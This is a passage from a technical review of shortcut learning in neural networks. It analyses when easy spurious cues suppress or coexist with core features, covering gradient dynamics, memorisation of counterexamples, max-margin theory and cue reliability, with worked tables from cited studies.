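They state that the best s falls to zero as c grows without limit, and that the shortcut persists because real training stops at a finite c. But minimising this loss gives a different limit. With c = 0, the best s is the log-odds, as before. As c becomes large, it approaches half the log-odds:

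s → ½ log(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 95%, the shortcut's best contribution falls from 2.9 to about 1.5 and goes no lower. Even when the core feature classifies every example correctly, a little extra confidence on 95% of them outweighs a little less on the other 5%, so the loss continues to favor using the shortcut. This is a stronger argument for the shortcut's persistence than the paper's own. At p = 60%, the best contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.2. It was small from the start, which may be why the shortcut fades there.

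A network can keep the shortcut without losing accuracy. A counterexample has a margin of c − s, so the network classifies it correctly whenever c is larger than s. But c could fall below s again in a new setting that weakens the core feature, such as blurred photographs in which the animals are hard to make out.

The same calculation shows that the slowdown is worst before the network has learned much about the core feature, and eases during training. When c is large, the gradient on the core feature is 2√(p(1 − p)) times what it would be in a network with the same c and no shortcut. As c grows, this ratio rises from 0.19 to 0.44 at p = 95%, and from 0.04 to 0.20 at p = 99%. Qiu and colleagues plot the same easing numerically.

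Whether reliance on the easy cue persists depends partly on the loss function. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for how a linear classifier trains on data with very many dimensions. The data form two clouds of points. A point's cloud predicts its label correctly 90% of the time, while a linear rule predicts it correctly every time. The classifier first aligns with the direction between the clouds, then turns away from it and aligns almost perfectly with the linear rule.

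Jain and colleagues used squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between the output and a target of +1 or −1. In the simplified network, the best shortcut contribution under squared loss is (1 − c)(2p − 1). This falls to zero when the core feature reaches its target at c = 1, and any use of the shortcut then adds error. Cross-entropy has no such target, so more confidence in the correct label always lowers the loss. The choice of loss probably explains only part of the difference, because a linear classifier also has no separate neurons that could retain an old shortcut.

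The length of the delay also has a different source in their model. The classifier learns the shortcut about 160 times faster than the true rule because the clouds are far apart relative to their spread. This is a difference in availability, and p doesn't appear directly in either timescale.

### A proof for the smallest interesting case

LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a nonlinear network through training without assuming that it had already learned the shortcut. Their inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the exclusive-or function, or XOR), and neither entry alone helps predict it. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label with probability p, and the rest are noise. This is a very small version of the parity task, with a two-entry core feature and a one-entry shortcut.

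The network has one hidden layer, and both layers train together on fresh batches. Each hidden neuron has input weights and a single output weight, which determines whether the neuron pushes the prediction toward one label or the other. The proof tracks four parts of the input weights: the part that helps with XOR, the part that works against it, the weight on the shortcut, and the weights on the noise entries.

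Training begins with a brief alignment phase. A neuron that pushes the output toward the positive label helps detect the shortcut only if its shortcut weight is also positive, and one that pushes toward the negative label needs a negative shortcut weight. About half the neurons start with mismatched signs. Gradient descent corrects these within a number of updates proportional to √(log d/d)/η, where η is the learning rate.

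The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, and nothing suppresses them at this stage, but each update to a shortcut weight includes a constant push about √d times as large as the one for an XOR weight, or about 100 times as large with 10,000 entries. By the end of this phase, which takes roughly (log log d)/η updates, the network's answer is the third entry. Agreeing examples have a positive margin, and counterexamples have a negative margin of about the same size.

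Most of the training time belongs to the next phase. The shortcut weights keep growing but slow down, because the margins on the agreeing examples are now large. In the proof, a typical shortcut weight grows at a rate proportional to

p − 1/(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the average size of the margins. Meanwhile the gradient on the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as m increases. What began as a head start has become suppression.

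The theorem covers training for a time proportional to (log d)/η, or slightly less if the starting weights are larger. As d increases, accuracy on agreeing examples approaches 100% and accuracy on counterexamples approaches zero. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that this much training is enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. In one version of the theorem, the network starts with tiny weights and trains on far larger batches than Glasgow's result needs but still fails to learn XOR, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure either.

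The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink faster than 1/log d as the strings get longer. It follows training until m is about log log d, and the shortcut weights must keep growing for all that time. The growth rate above reaches zero when m equals the log-odds of the shortcut, the same balance point as before, so the log-odds must stay above log log d. This means that agreeing examples must outnumber counterexamples by more than about log d to one. With a constant share of counterexamples, such as 5%, this condition fails once the strings are long enough. The shortcut weights then overshoot their balance point and start to shrink, which weakens the suppression of XOR and gives the network a chance to learn it.

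The condition is hard to apply to a real dataset. The value of 1/log d is about 22% for d = 100, 14% for d = 1,000 and 8% for d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Whether 5% is small enough depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 5% counterexamples are enough for a model to learn the core feature.

### When XOR overtakes the shortcut

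For training sets with a constant share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved only that the network learns the shortcut first. Their evidence about later training comes from simulations and a simplified one-neuron model.

In the simulations with enough counterexamples, the shortcut weights rise exponentially and then fall, and several neurons learn XOR at around update 500. The network eventually classifies agreeing examples and counterexamples perfectly. As in the earlier experiments, different neurons represent the two cues and the shortcut remains. The proof would be difficult to extend because it relies on opposite margins of about equal size on the two groups, and these runs show that this pattern breaks down when counterexamples are common.

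The simplified model reduces the network to one neuron with an XOR weight and a shortcut weight. It assumes that the neuron's output weight is always the same size as its shortcut weight. It starts at the balance point, where the squared shortcut weight equals the log-odds, and ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of

R = 2p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)).

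It overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of

log(√(log(p/(1 − p)))/w₀)/R,

where w₀ is the XOR weight at the start and time means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses w₀ = 0.001, roughly the typical size of one weight at the start of their main simulations, and their learning rate of 0.05.

| Counterexamples | Growth rate R | Crossing time | Updates at a learning rate of 0.05 |
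|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 16 | 320 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 | 370 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 | 530 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 570 | 11,400 |

Within the model, ignoring the feedback makes little difference, because the XOR weight is small until shortly before the crossing. The approximations behind the model matter more. They keep the main terms of the proof's equations and drop constant factors, so the last column gives orders of magnitude at best. The general pattern is more believable: training time less than doubles when counterexamples fall from 20% to 5%, but grows almost sevenfold when they fall from 1% to 0.1%.

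In the formula, the factor 2p(1 − p) is more trustworthy than the log-odds factor. It matches the total pull on the core feature from the earlier derivation, so it appears in two separate analyses. The log-odds factor comes from setting the output weight equal to the shortcut weight, which implies that a stronger shortcut helps the same neuron learn XOR. But in the simulations, the neurons that learn XOR have small shortcut weights.

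This assumption also gives an odd result for weak shortcuts. The rate R peaks at about 18% counterexamples, then falls to zero at 50%. Taken literally, this means a network can't learn XOR when the third entry is pure noise, which contradicts Glasgow's proof. The model is therefore useful only when counterexamples are fairly rare.

### Two results at 90% agreement

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's main illustration, 10% of the examples are counterexamples and the XOR weights remain heavily suppressed. Qiu and colleagues used the same proportion of counterexamples, but their networks learned the core feature. Task difficulty can't explain the difference, because one of the core features Qiu and colleagues used was a parity of ten entries, which is far harder to learn than XOR.

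Training length is a more likely explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained until the core feature emerged and recorded how long it took. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem concerns the time a network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. For their strings of 100 entries and learning rate of 0.05, (log d)/η is only about 92 updates, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The simplified model puts the crossing about 370 updates after the shortcut reaches its balance point, and reaching that point from small starting weights takes about another 370. We would therefore expect XOR to be suppressed over the first few hundred updates even if it eventually dominates.

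The share of counterexamples may also matter in itself. If the unspecified constants in the proof are close to one, its limit on the log-odds is about log log d, which is 1.5 with 100 entries. The log-odds are 2.2 with 10% counterexamples, which is above that limit, and 1.4 with 20%, which is below it. The 10% run would then be a case in which the shortcut keeps growing throughout the period the theorem covers. This is consistent with the explanation based on training length, because the theorem doesn't rule out learning XOR later.

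The illustration's network is also smaller, with ten hidden neurons compared with 100 in the standard network of Qiu and colleagues. An ideal solution to XOR needs at least four neurons, so a network of ten could have too few left if most of them learn the shortcut early. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar present a run with 1,000 entries and 100 neurons as a scaled-up version of the same phases, which counts against size as the main cause. Running both networks on the same task for much longer would be a better test than comparing the published runs.

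The training algorithm can change the outcome even on the same data. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) reused the staircase task at p = 90%, with a core feature on eight positions and a shortcut on one. They trained a three-layer network with SGD and with Adam, a widely used alternative that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. They then compared how decodable each cue was at the lowest training loss both networks reached.

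| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature, decoded correlation | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Shortcut, decoded correlation | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The shortcut was easier to decode than the core feature with SGD, but harder with Adam. One possible reason is that, according to the slowdown formula, a learned shortcut multiplies the core feature's gradient by 4p(1 − p), so plain gradient descent takes smaller steps. Adam divides by the recent gradient size, so if every gradient on a weight shrinks by the same factor, its steps stay about the same size. In practice, random variation between batches would weaken this protection, because the noise may not shrink with the signal.

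Vasudeva and colleagues prove a related result for a simpler task. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learns a bent boundary that draws on both cues. The proof doesn't cover the staircase data, but the experiment shows that we can't predict from an agreement rate alone how much of the core feature a network will learn, even with unlimited training data.

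## When are the exceptions memorised instead of learned from?

Real training sets are finite, so a network sees each counterexample many times and can lower its loss on a photograph of a cow on sand without learning anything about cows. If the photograph has a scratch in one corner that no other photograph shares, the network can memorise the example by tying the label "cow" to the scratch. It then classifies that photograph correctly, but the scratch doesn't help it recognise a new cow on sand. Qiu and colleagues found that with unlimited data, a network keeps learning the core feature from counterexamples, though slowly. Memorising the counterexamples can stop this learning early, because it removes most of their effect on the weights.

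Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the effect of input noise by training on two versions of the same synthetic data. Both had a perfect core feature and a stronger shortcut with p = 90%. In the first version, which contained only these two features, the model learned the shortcut, then shifted to the core feature and classified new counterexamples correctly. In the second, each input also contained its own random noise. The model used this noise to fit the training counterexamples and reached zero training loss, but failed on new counterexamples.

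### Larger models, worse exceptions

A model needs spare capacity to memorise the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender. They weighted the training examples so that the four combinations of label and shortcut counted equally.

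| Error on the worst group | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Large models, training | Large models, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so anyone looking only at the average would have preferred the large models. The result depends on the weighting, because without it models of every size did badly on the worst group. A small network is therefore no protection in ordinary training. Extra size cancels the benefit of the weighting, since once a model fits every example perfectly, giving some of them more weight cannot improve the fit.

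To find out which properties of the data cause this, the team simulated 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy numbers for the core feature and 100 for the shortcut. At p = 90%, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. At p = 50%, large models did better than all the small ones. Increasing model size also stopped raising worst-group error when the shortcut was noisier than the core feature or was replaced by pure noise.

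In this simulation, the noise in each of the core feature's numbers has a variance of 100 by default, so even the ideal way of combining them gives the right label only about 84% of the time. The shortcut is almost noiseless and agrees with the label 90% of the time.

### What an exception costs

Many different settings of a large model's weights can fit the training data perfectly. For linear models, according to theory, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier gives every training example a margin of at least 1 while keeping the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) as small as possible. Memorising an example takes extra weight, which increases the norm.

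Sagawa and colleagues compare what two kinds of model have to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the counterexamples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. They prove that the squared norm of the model's weights grows with the number of counterexamples in the first case and with the size of the whole dataset in the second.

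Suppose the animal is unrecognisable in 160 of the thousand photographs. A model that relies on the background has to memorise 50 images, fewer than the 160 it would have to memorise if it relied on the animal. If we then discard at random 900 of the images whose background matches the animal, 100 remain. The background is wrong in 50 of these and the animal is unrecognisable in only about 16, so relying on the animal now requires less memorisation.

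The team tried this by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data on CelebA. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. Their average errors were about the same. Discarding data also made larger models better on the worst group in all three datasets. No group had gained any examples, so the improvement must have come from the changed proportions.

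The theorem covers only an extreme case, with at least 100 counterexamples and a p of at least 99.95%. Together, these conditions require a dataset of at least about 200,000 examples.

### Cheap exceptions with a perfect core feature

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, objected that explanations like this one only work when the core feature is uninformative. A cow's shape is usually enough to identify it, yet networks still use the grass in the background. They therefore studied tasks in which the core feature always predicts the label correctly and a straight boundary separates the classes.

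In the simplest such task, the input is two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background at any p below 100%. Something about real images must break this result, and the researchers traced it to how the norm of the weights grows with the amount of data. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to images of digits, separating more images took larger weights. They did not explain why, but suspected that larger samples contain more hard cases.

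It follows that classifying the few counterexamples without the shortcut takes smaller weights than classifying the whole dataset without it. They call this gap a geometric skew. Let R be the first norm divided by the second. For a shortcut of strength 1, they prove that its weight in the max-margin classifier lies between

1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1.

As p approaches 100%, counterexamples become rarer, R falls towards zero and the lower limit on the shortcut's weight rises towards 1. The weight is at least 0.6 at R = 0.04 and at most 0.11 at R = 0.9.

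A version of the thousand photographs shows where the gap comes from. In this version, the animal has strength 1, the background has strength 3, and each photograph has a private detail of strength 20 that appears nowhere else. Using the animal alone takes a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1, for a squared norm of 1. Using the background alone takes a weight of 1/3, for a squared norm of 0.11, but puts each counterexample at a margin of −1. Raising that margin to 1 takes a weight of 0.1 on the counterexample's private detail, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm. Using the background and memorising k exceptions therefore gives a squared norm of 0.11 + 0.01k, which is smaller than the squared norm for the animal as long as there are fewer than 89 exceptions.

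The max-margin classifier mixes these strategies. Solving for it exactly gives the following contributions to the margin of a new photograph, whose own private detail has no learned weight:

| Agreeing images | Counterexamples | Share of counterexamples | Animal | Background | New counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 5% | 0.36 | 0.55 | wrong |
| 9,950 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.61 | wrong |
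| 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.47 | right |
| 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 0.83 | 0.15 | right |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 | right |

A 5% share of counterexamples is too small for the classifier to learn from in a dataset of 1,000, but a 1% share is enough in a dataset of 10,000. The geometric skew changes accordingly, with R at 0.39 in the first row and 0.76 in the fourth. The number of agreeing images matters only while it is small. With 50 counterexamples, the classifier starts to fail once there are more than about 143 agreeing images, and adding thousands more changes little.

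The example makes memorisation easy, because every photograph has a detail that no other photograph shares. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a model can memorise the exceptions instead of learning from them even without such details. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, so it had too few weights to give each example its own. The core feature predicted the label perfectly, the shortcut was ten times as strong with p = 90%, and the other 298 inputs were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On new data it scored about 90% on agreeing examples and about 30% on counterexamples, and 50,000 passes through the data did not fix this.

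The model only has to memorise about 100 counterexamples, and it can use their noise to do so. Suppose its weights are the sum of the counterexamples' noise patterns, each multiplied by its label. Each counterexample then gains a margin proportional to d, the number of inputs, because its own pattern is in the sum. For an agreeing example, the patterns mostly cancel, so its margin shifts only in proportion to √d. With enough inputs, the model can therefore correct the counterexamples while barely affecting the agreeing examples.

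They prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is strong enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are counterexamples, and the number of inputs, d, is at least a constant times k log(3n). Here k is the number of counterexamples and n the number of examples. If d is fixed, the last condition mainly limits k, since n enters only through a logarithm. If d grows in proportion to n, it limits the share k/n instead, apart from the logarithm.

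Puli and colleagues conclude that maximising the smallest margin is the wrong goal when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, because it lets agreeing examples have much larger margins than counterexamples. They propose loss functions that also penalise margins above a target. In their linear task, with more examples than input dimensions, only the classifier that uses the core feature alone gives every example the same margin. Their losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in image and language networks.

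### Slow to unlearn

Even without a geometric skew, training can stop before the shortcut has faded. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. In the task with two numbers, the first update moves the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 at p = 95%. Later updates have to reduce the background weight relative to the animal weight, but by then the gradients are small. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) prove that the shortcut's early contribution also grows with 2p − 1 in a network with one hidden layer.

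When the data has no geometric skew, the ratio between the shortcut's contribution and the core feature's contribution shrinks only as fast as 1/log t, where t is training time. The upper limit on this ratio is proportional to the shortcut's log-odds. The table uses the earlier simplified network, in which the background's contribution settles near half the log-odds.

| Agreement rate p | Background relative to animal, when the animal contributes 5 | When the animal contributes 10 |
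|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 7% |
| 95% | 29% | 15% |
| 99% | 45% | 23% |

Reaching the second column of percentages takes about 150 times as much training as reaching the first. The background never outweighs the animal here, so it causes no errors until conditions change.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, because a boundary that separates an image also separates its copies. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut, both for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. The number of distinct counterexamples was the same in both conditions, so this route to shortcut reliance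 depends on their share of the training data.

### Regularisation and size in regression

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculate how much of a shortcut a model learns when it predicts a number by minimising squared error. For a picture of a boat on blue water, their method amounts to replacing the boat with an unrelated object and measuring the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

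A linear model with more examples than weights learns no spurious correlation on average if it is trained without a penalty on large weights. Adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm of the weights, makes the model use the shortcut. As the penalty grows, reliance on the shortcut rises from zero, peaks, and then falls once the penalty is large enough to shrink every output. Under the paper's assumptions, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test error lies on the rising part of this curve. Tuning a model for test accuracy therefore selects some reliance on the shortcut, which helps as long as the correlation holds in new data, for example if boats still appear on blue water.

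The general formula involves large matrices, but it simplifies if each core coordinate has one shortcut coordinate of equal variance, with a correlation of α between them. The learned spurious correlation is then

α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

where τ is an effective penalty that grows with the ridge penalty. For two-valued cues, α is 2p − 1. At τ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.02 for p = 80%, 0.14 for 95% and 0.34 for 99%, and at τ = 0 it gives zero for all three. A strong correlation thus makes a model much more sensitive to a small penalty.

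Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide model with random, fixed hidden units makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a ridge penalty, even when it is trained without a penalty. The size of the implied penalty depends on how nonlinear the hidden units are and on the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. Doubling the data at the same p halves the penalty. Once the model's width is much larger than the number of examples, widening it further has no effect. This mechanism differs from memorising counterexamples, but it also makes a fixed agreement rate less harmful in a larger dataset.

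### How much do image networks memorise?

Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction on each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image. The dependence was stronger for counterexamples, as the theory predicts. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing up to three units of a trained ResNet-50 could shift its training accuracy by 12 percentage points on a counterexample group, but by at most about 2 points on an agreeing group. Accuracy on new counterexamples stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these units held details of particular images.

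But the same network had not memorised most of what it needed to:

| Waterbirds group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |

Memorisation can account for the gap of 12 or 13 points between training and test accuracy on the counterexamples. It can't directly account for the remaining training errors, which include more than half of the landbirds on water. Those misclassified examples were still affecting the weight updates when training stopped, so this looks more like slow learning than completed memorisation. The max-margin results describe where training ends up after the network has fitted every example, and a practical network may never get there.

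### Number or share?

The absolute number of counterexamples matters more than their share when the core feature alone fits nearly every example, agreeing examples are plentiful, and training continues until the network has fitted the exceptions. Extra agreeing images then add little to what the network must memorise, whether it relies on the core feature or the shortcut, so the outcome depends on whether the exceptions are few enough to memorise easily. The share matters more if the core feature is noisy, because each extra agreeing image then adds to what the network must memorise if it relies on the core feature. The share also matters more if training stops early or if the capacity to memorise grows with the dataset.

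Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, provide some evidence on the effect of the number of counterexamples. They trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds, which have fewer counterexamples but roughly the same share of them, and held the number of training steps fixed. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A smaller subset also has fewer birds of every kind, so the loss of counterexamples may not be the only cause of that fall. A cleaner test would follow the table of photographs above, comparing 50 counterexamples in 1,000 images with 50 in 10,000 and 500 in 10,000.

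Small numbers also make coincidences likely. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates the chance that an irrelevant detail found in half of all images is either present in all n examples of a rare class or absent from all of them. That chance is 2^(1 − n), or 1 in 16 for five examples and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. Out of a thousand such details, around 60 would match across five examples, and probably none would match across twenty. The same should hold for counterexamples. Five cows on sand are likely to share some accidental detail that lets a network fit all of them with one false rule. The size of the rest of the dataset doesn't change that probability, although other images can show that the rule is false.

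Networks also learn more from some examples than from others. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) planted a line in 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, or 2% of that class. They then added the line to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. The network relied on the line little or not at all when the 100 images had the easiest content to learn, and heavily when they had the hardest. Both conditions had the same number of images with the line, the same share of the class, and the same rate of agreement between line and label.

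This fits the account based on how much learning a shortcut saves, since it saves the most on images that the network would otherwise have to memorise. It also qualifies the earlier estimate that a watermark on 4% of photographs would have little influence, which assumed all photographs were equally hard. By the same reasoning, a network should learn more about cows from a clear photograph of a cow on sand than from a blurred one, which it may memorise. But Mulchandani and Kim varied the difficulty of the images that carried the shortcut, not of the counterexamples, so their experiment doesn't test this directly.

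## Can an easy cue displace a harder one that predicts better?

In the examples so far, the harder cue has usually predicted the label perfectly. In natural data it often doesn't, because a fence may hide the animal or the photograph may be blurred. A network that relies on an easy cue in such data may be losing accuracy, or it may be using the evidence correctly. To tell which, we have to work out how much weight each cue deserves.

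### An 80% cue against a 90% cue

Hermann and Lampinen compare the effects of a cue's ease and reliability in a small experiment. Each input is a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contain an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 contain a hard cue that requires an XOR. The hard cue matches the label in 90% of examples, while the easy cue's match rate varies from 50% (chance) to 100%. They train a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measure how much it relies on each cue by testing it on data in which the other cue is uninformative.

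When the easy cue is close to chance, the network relies on the hard one. As the easy cue improves, the network shifts toward it. At 80% reliability, the network already relies more on the easy cue, even though the hard cue still predicts better.

This preference lowers accuracy. If the two cues err independently, they are right 97% of the time when they agree, and the hard cue is right 69% of the time when they disagree. The best classifier therefore always gives the hard cue's answer and uses the easy cue only to adjust its confidence. It scores 90%, while a network that followed the easy cue would score 80%.

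Decoders could reliably recover the hard cue from the network's last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. They could recover the easy cue fairly well even when it was useless. Single inputs from the hard half were still about 80% decodable, so the network had kept much of the information about these inputs but not the combination of them that predicts the label.

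With only 256 examples, though, an 80% cue has about 51 exceptions and a 90% cue has about 26. A network can memorise that many, so the result may depend on the size of the dataset.

### A noisy line among perfect slabs

Shah and colleagues tested a more lopsided case by adding noise to the linear coordinate in their slab data. In 90% of examples, the coordinate still separates the classes. In the other 10%, it takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, so its sign is right half the time and the coordinate alone predicts 95% of labels. Each of the other 49 coordinates is a seven-slab cue that predicts every label. The researchers trained six fully connected networks of different sizes.

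| Data | Range of accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 98.4–99.9% |
| New examples | 94.0–94.9% |
| New examples, slabs scrambled | 94.1–94.6% |
| New examples, linear coordinate scrambled | 49.7–49.8% |

Scrambling 49 perfect cues made almost no difference, although the same networks reached 100% accuracy on new examples when they trained on the slabs alone. The researchers had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and chosen the settings with the best validation accuracy. They note that this doesn't rule out a variant of the training method that could learn the slabs.

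The noisy coordinate behaves more like a perfect cue with 90% coverage than like a background with 5% counterexamples. When its value is close to zero, it is weak evidence for either label. A network that relies on it therefore has margins near zero on those examples, and they contribute about as much to the gradient as they did at the start of training. Gradient starvation alone can't explain why the networks didn't learn the slabs from them.

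The gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the networks memorised the ambiguous examples instead. They also had fewer useful examples than the networks trained on slabs alone, because only about a tenth of the examples still strongly influenced training once the linear coordinate was learned. Training on slabs alone with a tenth of the data would show how much of the failure comes from having fewer useful examples.

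### How much data the better cue needs

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* offers a way to predict when a network will switch to the better cue. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the rule itself, and the information needed to correct the rule's predictions. The cost of the rule is fixed, but the cost of the corrections grows with the number of examples. If L is the length of a rule in bits and h is the average cost of correcting it on one example, the harder rule becomes worthwhile when the number of examples exceeds

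N = (L_hard − L_easy) / (h_easy − h_hard).

For a cue that is present in every example, h depends only on how often the cue is right. h is 0.72 bits when the cue is right 80% of the time, 0.47 at 90% and 0.29 at 95%. The table assumes that the harder rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe.

| Easy cue right | Hard cue right | Bits saved per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.72 | 1,400 |
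| 95% | 100% | 0.29 | 3,500 |
| 99% | 100% | 0.08 | 12,400 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| 85% | 90% | 0.14 | 7,100 |

With 256 examples, the 90% cue saves only about 65 bits compared with the 80% cue. If the 90% cue is an XOR that takes more than 65 bits to describe, the easier 80% cue gives better compression despite being less accurate.

The researchers tested the theory on their coloured digits by training networks on datasets of different sizes. They recorded the size at which shuffling the digits began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colours. This switch happened at a smaller size when the colour was noisier. Across this and their other tests, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sharp change.

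The team based its predictions on measurements of the networks, estimating the length of a rule from how much data a network needs to learn one cue when everything else in the images is shuffled. The high correlation therefore means that learning curves for separate cues largely predict which cue a network will use when they appear together. If the colour had also strongly suppressed learning of the digit, the observed switches should have come much later than predicted.

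More data doesn't always make a network more robust, because the most predictive cue may be a shortcut. In another version of the task, the watermarks were harder to learn than the digits but predicted the label better. With enough data, the networks switched from using the digits to using the watermarks.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found a similar effect of dataset size with parity cues. One cue was spread over 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. The other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% accuracy. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a standard multilayer network and a small Transformer used the cue that predicted better in every combination.

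The Transformer got more training steps as the dataset grew, and a test on a single 18-bit parity showed that it needed them. With a fixed 10,000 steps, it scored 76% on new data after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50% after training on 80,000. With 100,000 steps, the larger dataset gave 100%. In other tests with one cue, the Transformer handled noise better than the multilayer network and long parities worse. Paren cautions that this is not a direct comparison of architectures, because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularisation. Even so, the results suggest that the trade-off between reliability and ease differs between networks.

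### How much reliance is correct?

To separate reliability from ease, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is the cue's prediction, so a larger μ makes the cue more reliable. The sign is right 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 80% when μ is 0.84. The noise in the two numbers can also be correlated, and the main experiments use a correlation of 0.6.

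Because the researchers know how the data arise, they can compare a network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given both cues. Here linear discriminant analysis finds it. If σ is the noise correlation, the optimal weights are proportional to

μ_s − σμ_c for the shortcut, and μ_c − σμ_s for the core feature.

The table applies this to a core feature that is right 90% of the time.

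| Shortcut right | Shortcut's optimal weight relative to core, σ = 0 | Same, σ = 0.6 | Best accuracy, σ = 0 | Best accuracy, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| 85% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| 70% | 0.41 | −0.25 | 91.7% | 90.6% |

How much a network should rely on a shortcut depends on the shortcut's redundancy with the core feature as well as its own reliability. A shortcut with 80% accuracy should get two-thirds of the core feature's weight if their noise is independent, but less than a tenth if their noise has a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, a shortcut with accuracy below about 78% should get a negative weight, because it is more useful for cancelling shared noise than for predicting the label.

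A similar result holds for a model that learns two tasks at once. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) derives the best classifier for one task and finds that this classifier uses the other task's cue whenever the two tasks' labels are correlated.

Showing that a network uses a partial cue therefore doesn't show that the cue is harmful. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) suggests a stricter test for image classifiers: a cue is harmful if it triggers a class without the object present. For example, a classifier may label an image "hummingbird" when it shows a bird feeder but no hummingbird. Such mistakes may never affect test accuracy.

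Hermann and colleagues instead measure the network against an optimal classifier. They feed the network 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers and compare its answers with the sign of each number. The resulting reliance score runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to 1 for one that uses only the shortcut. The network's shortcut bias is its score minus the optimal classifier's score.

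A network can have a positive bias and still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. With an 85% shortcut and a noise correlation of 0.6, the optimal score is about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.5 would score −0.17. It would still rely more on the core feature, but less than it should.

### Strength, depth and nonlinearity

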